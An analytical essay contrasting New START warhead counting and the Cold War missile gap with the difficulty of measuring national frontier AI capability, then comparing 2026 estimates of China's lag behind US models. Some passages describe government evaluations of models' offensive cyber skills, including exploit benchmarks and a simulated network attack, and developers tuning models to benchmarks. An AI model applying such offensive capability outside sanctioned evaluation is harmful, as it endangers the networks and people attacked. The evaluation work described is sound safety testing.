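# Obstacles to measuring a nation's frontier AI capability

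## What makes warheads countable, and how AI models differ

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A small number of companies build such models, and governments increasingly treat the models' capabilities as part of national strength. Clancy and Naugle write in *AI Sovereignty* (2026) that nations expect AI to improve their economies, their competitive position and their overall power. Governments with this view want to know how strong they and their rivals are in AI. Daniels and Chang note in *National Power After AI* (2021) that generations of analysts have searched, without success, for a measure of national power that would show who is ahead without a war.

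The United States and Russia had something close to a count of nuclear forces, because these forces have physical properties that make counting feasible. A warhead is a discrete object that sits on a missile, and the missile is kept in a silo, in a submarine or on a vehicle with a home base. Missiles and their launch sites take years to build. A warhead's explosive yield is also more or less fixed. Its makers know the yield from tests, and it does not increase with the skill of the crew.

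### How New START counted

The *New START Treaty*, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

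Definitions take up much of the treaty's text. Each deployed missile counts as one missile, and its warhead count is the number of re-entry vehicles (the cones that bring warheads back through the atmosphere) actually fitted to it, whatever their yield. A deployed bomber counts as one warhead however many it could carry, which is a convention the negotiators agreed on, not a measurement. The treaty also specifies when a weapon starts to count: an ICBM when it first leaves the factory, a silo when workers have installed and closed its door, and a missile submarine's launchers when the submarine is launched.

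Each side then declared its weapons in a shared database, which listed their number, type and location, with a serial number for every missile and bomber. Each government notified the other when something moved. An analyst quoted in NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026) said the two exchanged more than 25,000 such notifications over the treaty's life. Deployed land-based launchers had to stay at declared bases, and a missile in transit between facilities had to arrive within 30 days. Both governments also promised not to hide weapons from the other's satellites.

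Inspectors checked the declarations. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year, ten to operational bases and eight to places such as storage, repair and test sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, which the hosts could cover as long as the number remained visible. One missile is a small sample, but a government that meant to cheat could not know which one the inspectors would choose. Both countries used all 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

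Slow production also made counting easier, because a count stayed nearly accurate for about a year. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens a year in the 1980s. An American inspector at the Votkinsk missile plant, working under an earlier treaty, called the job monotonous because months could pass without a missile to inspect.

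The count still left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and warheads in storage, and American officials worried that it would not cover some new Russian systems. It also depended on consent. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) records that Russia has not allowed inspections since 2022 and stopped sending data and notifications after it announced a suspension in February 2023. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Moscow and Washington were holding no talks on a successor.

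Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists expects the United States and Russia to return to worst-case planning and load hundreds more warheads onto existing missiles, each fearing that the other is doing the same (quoted in NDTV, *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*).

### The missile gap

American planners had been in that position before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and within weeks put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. By that June, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had accepted the claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), an internal CIA history from the early 1970s that the agency declassified four decades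 later. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead that became known as the missile gap.

The US agencies had little evidence. They could track Soviet test flights, and in August 1959 a panel of outside experts noticed that there had been only 25, not the 30 to 40 it had expected. The panel concluded, correctly, that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace. But by early February 1960 nobody had identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites.

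The agencies produced a number anyway. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which they approved on 9 February 1960, predicted 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961. According to its foreword, the critical judgement concerned Soviet goals. Analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet planners would need for various purposes, given the expected accuracy of the missile and the expected number of American targets, and then judged which purpose the planners had in mind. The low end of the range matched the output of one factory and the high end the output of two. Air Force intelligence thought that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, so its figures for later years were higher. Earlier estimates had counted missiles, but this one gave priority to missiles on launchers because a missile in a warehouse cannot be fired.

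At a closed hearing in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson wanted the CIA director, Allen Dulles, to explain "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". A week earlier, the defence secretary had told Congress that there was no missile gap, on the ground that the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The agencies still disagreed with one another. Their 1960 estimates of the Soviet missile force in mid-1961 ranged from 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force), according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

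Photographs of Soviet territory, taken by the U-2 spy plane and then the Corona reconnaissance satellites, ended most of the argument. The agencies now put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), issued on 21 September. The table compares the two estimates, and the Air Force's dissent from each, with the numbers that analysts later established.

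| ICBM launchers | Estimate of February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Air Force, September 1961 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (as of September) | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | no figure | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The earlier estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The later one was still somewhat high for 1961, but its forecast range for 1963 included the true figure. The new evidence also made the agencies more confident in their existing estimate of 250 to 300 Soviet medium-range launchers, most of them in range of Europe. Two of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes were in places nobody had suspected, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty.

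*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, blames the episode on Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of the Soviet tests. It adds that there was a gap in missile programmes, but that it favoured the United States. Parkinson and Potter say the agencies were misled by their best evidence, the continued testing of the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM. The Soviets went on testing the missile after they had decided to deploy very few.

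So counts of missiles can also be wrong for years. Satellites solved the problem because they were well suited to finding launch complexes, which are large, stay in one place, and in the field looked much like the ones analysts already knew from the Soviet test ranges. The complexes also took a long time to build. The high end of the 1961 forecast assumed that the Soviets could cut the time to bring a site into service to about 18 months, which still gave a satellite plenty of chances to see one under construction.

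### The same properties in a frontier model

A frontier model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial storage drive. Anyone who holds the file can copy it and leave the original in place. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anybody to download and run, so it makes little sense to ask which country's arsenal contains it.

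Counting a country's models is therefore a poor way to measure its AI capability, because a country with one copy of its best model can make more. The number of copies it can run at the same time depends on its compute, the computing power that its chips provide for training or running AI models. Location is also less informative for models than for warheads. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the image does not show which model is running inside or how good it is.

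Ability is even harder to measure. Testers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but the score depends partly on how they run the test. Suppose a model solves a certain hard problem in one attempt out of ten. If the tester allows one attempt, the chance of success is 10 per cent. If the tester allows twenty independent attempts and has some way to recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, even though the model's weights are the same.

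A harness is the software around a model that can give it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Choosing a good harness is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so a tester's failure to elicit a skill does not show that the model lacks it. It is therefore safest to treat a score as a lower bound, especially for dangerous abilities. However, a score can also overstate a model's ability, for instance when the test questions were in its training data.

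A developer can replace its best model within weeks, or improve the existing one with further training without renaming it, so an evaluation that takes a month may describe a model that has already been superseded. Under New START, the owner of a new type of weapon exhibited the first item so that the other side could confirm its characteristics. This procedure could work because new types were rare. The treaty also specified that, for counting purposes, an ICBM begins to exist when it leaves the factory. For a model, the corresponding moment might be the end of the main training run, the first use by the company's own staff or the public release, and these can be months apart.

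The last difference is ownership. The parties to New START were governments declaring their own weapons. A private company usually holds a frontier model's weights and knows best what the model can do, so a government may be unable to declare its own country's strength accurately even if it wants to. Many companies also have an internal model at any given time, which they have trained and may be using but have not released, and the government may not know about it until the company chooses to disclose it.

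Any laboratory with an internet connection and a modest budget can put thousands of questions to a rival country's released model and publish the results, whereas no American engineer could test-fire a Soviet missile. The evidence on released models is therefore richer than anything Dulles had. A count can also be useful without being perfect. New START left out whole classes of weapon and counted each bomber as one warhead, yet both governments relied on it. It worked because the two sides had agreed on a unit and let each other inspect. AI has no agreed unit, and access to unreleased models is uneven.

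### Four things that "national AI capability" can mean

Some of the confusion comes before any measurement, because the phrase covers at least four different things.

The narrowest measure of a country's frontier AI capability is the best model its developers have released. Released models are the easiest to test because outsiders can use them, and most published estimates of the US lead over China compare them. This measure understates what the country can do whenever a developer is holding back a better model.

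When people ask who is ahead, they usually mean something closer to the best model that any domestic firm holds, released or not. Evidence about that model comes mainly from the firms. A rival government has to infer what they have from hints, much as the CIA drew conclusions about missiles from test flights, and the home government may not be much better informed.

A state may also want to know how much AI capability it can use for its own purposes. A highly capable model in a company's data centre is of little use to a ministry with no contract for it, no legal power to demand it and no staff who can use it. Daniels and Chang give an example from computing hardware: the US government's own supercomputers tended to be specialised for work other than AI and had security rules that made them hard to share, so commercial cloud services might serve its needs better. They also recall that the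 US Air Force preferred crewed aircraft and adopted ICBMs only under direct pressure from President Eisenhower. This third quantity can be much smaller than the second, but it can also be larger, because a state with no frontier developer of its own can download and use a foreign open-weight model.

Of the things a government might count, the inputs to AI (chips, electric power, talent and data) are the most like missiles. They are physical or human, slow to accumulate and partly visible from outside, which is why governments like to use chip counts as a substitute for measuring the models. Clancy and Naugle build a notional index that measures a nation's AI power by its total computing capacity and the number of frontier models it can field in the newest generation, in the last three generations and in all of them. They compare this with the way analysts rate air forces by generations of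 fighter aircraft. A separate ratio shows how much of the total a nation controls without foreign help. The analogy is useful for describing dependence, since a country that flies from borrowed carriers can lose them. It is weaker as a measure of capability, because ten fighters are worth more than one, but a tenth frontier model adds far less to a country that can already copy its best. The index also omits improvements in training methods, so two countries with the same computing capacity and number of frontier models would score the same even if one got much more out of each chip.

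The four meanings can rank the same two countries differently. Suppose a company in country A has the world's best model but keeps it internal, while companies in country B release slightly weaker models that B's army and ministries use every day. B is ahead in released models and probably in what the state can direct, A is ahead in what domestic firms hold, and either might be ahead in inputs. The claim that one country is "ahead in AI" is therefore neither definitely true nor definitely false until the speaker picks one of these meanings.

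Some analysts would set all four aside and measure power by adoption, meaning how widely firms, armies and agencies use AI, or by outcomes such as growth and victories. They have a case. Daniels and Chang expect state power to turn on what a country needs to adopt AI effectively, including organisations that have adapted to it. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that resources are not power in themselves and that inputs make poor proxies. Cost overruns, for example, raise a defence budget without adding any capability. But Kitchen also argues that power is a capacity, which can exist without succeeding. Few people would call the United States of the 1960s weaker than North Vietnam because it failed to get its way there. Outcomes also arrive late, which is the main reason to treat the frontier separately. A dangerous new skill, such as breaking into computer systems,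 appears first in one or two of the most capable models, and a government has to learn of it before it is widely adopted if it hopes to prepare. Adoption is also easier to measure than frontier capability, since statistical offices already know how to survey firms about the technology they use.

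## Rival estimates of the US lead over China in 2026

Several organisations estimated in 2026 how far China's best AI models trailed America's. Stanford University put the gap at 2.7 per cent in April, a US government agency put it at eight months in May, and analysts at Bloomberg put it at about 3 per cent in the autumn. In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 points on a widely used index, compared with 65 for the best American one. All of these are estimates of the first of the four quantities above, the best model that a country's developers have released. They differ mainly because the testers chose different tasks and different ways of turning the results into one number.

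### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The eight-month estimate came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which is part of the standards institute NIST. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and roughly equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. This kind of estimate is the number of months since the leader's best model was at the follower's current level.

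CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains and says it committed to them before seeing the results. Two were held out, meaning that developers do not have the tasks and so cannot train on them. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract-reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built and in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

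| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
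| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | All five | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

To get from nine percentages to one score, CAISI used an approach inspired by item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for analysing exams. Each model *i* has an unknown ability θᵢ, each task *j* has an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

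pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises towards 1 the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, so nobody has to decide beforehand which tasks are hard. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The method can also compare models that were not all given the same tests.

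CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks in this way, weighting the five domains equally and the benchmarks within each domain equally. It then drew a straight line through each country's successive record-holders. The horizontal distance between the two lines, roughly eight months, is China's lag.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiply the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek V4 solves once in ten tries, GPT-5.5 should succeed about six times in ten. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so the true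 factor is probably between 11 and 18.

No row of the table shows a gap that large. On the cyber benchmark, GPT-5.5's odds are only about five times DeepSeek's. One reason is that a benchmark usually contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that neither can, which brings their percentages closer together. Another is that the formula gives each model a single ability score, even when its results are uneven. DeepSeek V4 did better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and much worse on cyber, so the result of averaging over them depends on the mix of tasks.

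### Three benchmarks and six months

DeepSeek's own technical report rated V4 much more favorably. On benchmarks the company selected, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

The same contrast appears in CAISI's own data. Over the last six benchmarks in the table, DeepSeek V4 averages 87.8 per cent and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2, which is consistent with DeepSeek's claim of parity. Over the first three, which test cyber, programming and abstract reasoning, DeepSeek V4 averages 41 per cent and Opus 4.6 averages 56. The difference between a two-month and an eight-month lag therefore comes largely from these three tests.

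People who follow Chinese models closely describe something milder than the obvious suspicion that DeepSeek trained for the public tests. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* reviews a model from DeepSeek's competitor Z.ai. It calls the overall results excellent, but finds that the harder a benchmark was to target, the worse the model did on it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, on that model's successor, defends the published scores as genuine. It adds that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals, and that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

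Interconnects describes this as standard practice across the industry, including at American laboratories. The cyber benchmark is also public, so secrecy cannot explain the whole pattern. If DeepSeek V4 does well on a narrower range of tasks than its rivals, both figures can be right, each for a different set of tasks.

There are also reasonable objections to the grader, CAISI. It "likely has its own political agenda", according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The site contrasted CAISI's chart, which shows the gap widening, with the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which shows it staying roughly constant.

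Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench, so they must trust that its tasks do not happen to suit American models. But if CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them. The other held-out benchmark offers some reassurance, since it comes from outside the government and DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on it, compared with 16 on PortBench.

The harness is harder to assess. CAISI ran the models in the same general-purpose harness, with a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and token budget. But it ran DeepSeek V4 with the developer's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out a configuration error. A poor harness would exaggerate the lag only if it lowered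 DeepSeek V4's scores more than the American models' scores.

CAISI's next result was more favourable to China, which is modest evidence against the charge of bias. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, CAISI found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so it lagged by about six months overall and about four months in cyber skills. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

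The May and July estimates do not establish that China gained two months on the United States in that time. The July suite left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, slightly below DeepSeek V4's 44.

### What 2.7 per cent means

Two weeks before CAISI's report, The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index had found the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the gap "has effectively closed".

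The 2.7 per cent figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* likens the resulting ratings to those in chess. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, 39 more than the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, which had 1,464. Dividing 39 by 1,464 gives 2.7 per cent.

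This percentage has no clear meaning, because the zero of a chess-style scale is arbitrary and only differences between ratings matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions about votes would not change, but the gap would become 1.6 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 would make it 8.4 per cent. The same division applied to CAISI's scores would put DeepSeek V4 57.5 per cent behind GPT-5.5, a figure whose meaning is equally unclear.

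A difference of *d* points in chess-style ratings is best read as an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). With a 39-point lead, voters would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's about 56 times in 100. The leader would beat DeepSeek's best entry, rated 1,424, about 61 times in 100.

That finding suggests that people who tried both models noticed only a small difference. It doesn't contradict CAISI's 93 per cent, because the two figures measure different things. When both models answer an easy question correctly, the vote is close to random. The tasks that separate frontier models are often ones that few users ask about or whose answers few could check.

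The Next Web also compared the 2.7 per cent with the May 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points. The older figures were differences in benchmark scores, so the comparison cannot show how much the gap has shrunk.

### Bloomberg's falling percentages

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, has published rapidly shrinking estimates of the US lead. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Chinese models were 10 to 15 per cent behind on leading benchmarks over the preceding year, 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that the estimate had fallen to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

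A percentage of a benchmark score at least has a natural zero, but it depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Averaged over all nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 scores 17 per cent lower than GPT-5.5, but only 4 per cent lower when the three hardest for DeepSeek are left out.

The percentage gap also shrinks as scores approach the maximum, even if the follower is not catching up. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 50 on some benchmark, then 75, 90 and 96 at six-month intervals, and the other country repeats each score six months later. The follower is first 33 per cent behind, then 17 per cent, then 6 per cent, although it is always six months behind. This may explain some of the decline in Bloomberg's figures, but some of the decline probably reflects real progress, since the Chinese models released that summer were clearly better than their predecessors.

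The China Daily article also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, who said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied a similar lag in May.

### Epoch's months and points

The longest series of estimates of the lag in months comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method related to CAISI's. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than it, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months through December 2025, ranging from four to fourteen. It reached fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model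 first passed GPT-4, which dated from March 2023.

Measured daily, China's lag grows by one day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops. When Epoch's data ended, no Chinese model had matched o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so the lag was more than eight months. The lag is smallest on the day of a Chinese release, such as Kimi K3's in July 2026, so some of the differences between published estimates come only from when they were made.

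A separate analysis by Epoch AI covers open-weight models from January to May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the best open-weight models of those months were Chinese, so in practice this is another estimate of how far China is behind. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, and the lag averaged four months.

The four-month lag is shorter than the 8-point gap implies because of the rule Epoch used to decide when one model had caught up with another. The frontier has been gaining about 15 ECI points a year, so 8 points should take a little over six months. But ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. Under this rule, an open-weight model can match a closed model with a somewhat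 higher score, as long as the difference is not statistically significant. When Epoch instead required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six, roughly in line with the 8-point gap.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows how the strict rule works. Its ECI score was 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so the American frontier had by then been above Kimi K2.6's level for five months. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so the lenient rule could easily credit it with matching a newer model.

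Epoch's estimates of a seven-month lag for China and a four-month lag for open-weight models differ largely because Epoch used a different rule for each, so they do not show that China nearly halved its lag in 2026. Epoch thinks its four-month figure may well be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and leading American companies do not always release their most capable models.

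### An index that changed under its users

Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on a set of benchmarks. In mid-June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60 points, and the best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, had 44. Fable 5 was then unavailable to outside users, and the best available model had 56. The gap was therefore 16 or 12 points, depending on whether Fable 5 is counted.

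A month later the gap had almost disappeared. On 17 July Artificial Analysis placed Moonshot's new Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5. In August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each had 60 points and Claude Opus 5 had 63.

By late November the gap was back to 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but the scale had also changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower than Kimi K3 had in August, and Moonshot's newer flagship was unlikely to be that much worse. In September Artificial Analysis had replaced one component of the scale with a newer version and another with a test of business automation that has a private test set. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models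 also fell slightly further behind on added tests such as Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up.

Artificial Analysis has good reasons to keep revising its index, since old tests stop separating the best models. But because of these revisions, the change in the gap between August and November doesn't measure American progress alone. Separating the two effects would require scoring both generations of models on the same version of the index.

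### Kimi K3: close on one test, far behind on another

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, set off the year's most intense debate about whether China had caught up with the US. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

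*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates China's lag on several measures. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag was about a month and a half, because Kimi K3 scored between Opus 4.8 (49 days old) and Fable 5 (37 days old). On a preliminary ECI score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six months when comparing the two countries' trend lines instead of individual models. The blogger prefers the ECI, arguing that the Artificial Analysis index is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of it.

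Those lags all look backwards, but a government may care more about the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. To estimate it, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. The Chinese trend line reaches the model's estimated score in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. This forecast has a 90 per cent range of roughly nine to fourteen months and assumes that the trend holds.

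Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included twelve on vision and twelve on agent tasks, but none on cyber skills, biology or chemistry. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American government counterpart, CAISI, tested cyber skills in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

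The difference was largest at ExploitBench's highest level, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models reached this level on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

The two institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A model that is well behind on average can therefore be dangerous to a small, poorly defended network. However, the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

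The testers could run only a few evaluations for this assessment because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. That is the right choice for measuring what American companies have, but it overstates what an ordinary customer can get from the same models.

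The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from the outputs of American models, whose filters block the most advanced cyber answers. A general index would not have revealed this cyber weakness, whatever its cause. The weakness is also not a fixed feature of Chinese models, since UK AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

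### A private test that Chinese models won

Four months later, a smaller test suggested the opposite. On 23 November 2026 the Israeli company A Security published a comparison of two Chinese open-weight models with five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted vulnerabilities in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run and was the only model to find every vulnerability at least once over three runs. A Security built the test environments for this comparison, so no model could have trained on them.

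Each environment contained 14 vulnerabilities, so the first-place score of 93 per cent (13 out of 14) and the second-place score of 86 per cent (12 out of 14) were one vulnerability apart. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in third place, also found 86 per cent per run. With three runs per model, these scores are weak evidence for ranking the models. The test included no Anthropic models.

The tasks also differed. The models searched web applications for planted flaws as part of A Security's own four-agent system, while ExploitBench requires a working attack on one of the world's most heavily defended pieces of software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may well be excellent at the first task and far behind on the second.

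The cost figures were more striking than the ranking. A Security put DeepSeek's cost at $0.81 per confirmed finding, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. The comparison omits several parts of a full scan and uses different price bases for different models, but these flaws are unlikely to explain all of a more than tenfold difference. None of the estimates of the lag in months accounts for price. A buyer with a fixed budget may get more from a cheaper model that can make ten attempts than from a stronger one that can make only one.

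### How far the estimates agree

Estimates in months can at least go in one table, because they share a unit.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 months |
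| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier, on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6 by trend line |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of the broad estimates fall between six and eight months. Lower figures tend to come from a lenient rule, a single domain, an index that favours everyday tasks or, for DeepSeek's two months, benchmarks the developer chose itself. Mozilla's range and Zhang's two to three months are the main exceptions.

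By early December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six to seven months behind the US. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* put the lag at around six months and warned that this might soon change. Tom's Hardware said the lag could grow to nine months.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of estimates suggests. CAISI and Epoch use related statistics and some of the same public benchmarks, scaling01 borrowed Epoch's index, and ChinaTalk started from Epoch's seven months. A flaw in the shared benchmarks would affect all of the estimates. The estimates also date models by public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. That adjustment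 is a personal estimate, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

The estimates agree well enough to establish fairly reliably whether American developers led in 2026, and whether the lead was closer to half a year or to three years. A defence ministry cannot use them to determine whether a particular Chinese model can break into its networks. Kimi K3, for example, was six weeks behind by one general measure but could not complete a single browser exploit.

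Estimates expressed as percentages do not agree in the same way. Stanford's 2.7 per cent is a ratio of ratings on a scale with an arbitrary zero, and Bloomberg's 3 per cent is a shortfall on benchmarks. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap in November was 18 points, or 28 per cent of the leader's 65. Seven weeks earlier, China Daily had reported that the gap was at a record low.

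## METR's time horizons and FrontierMath: tests that models outgrew

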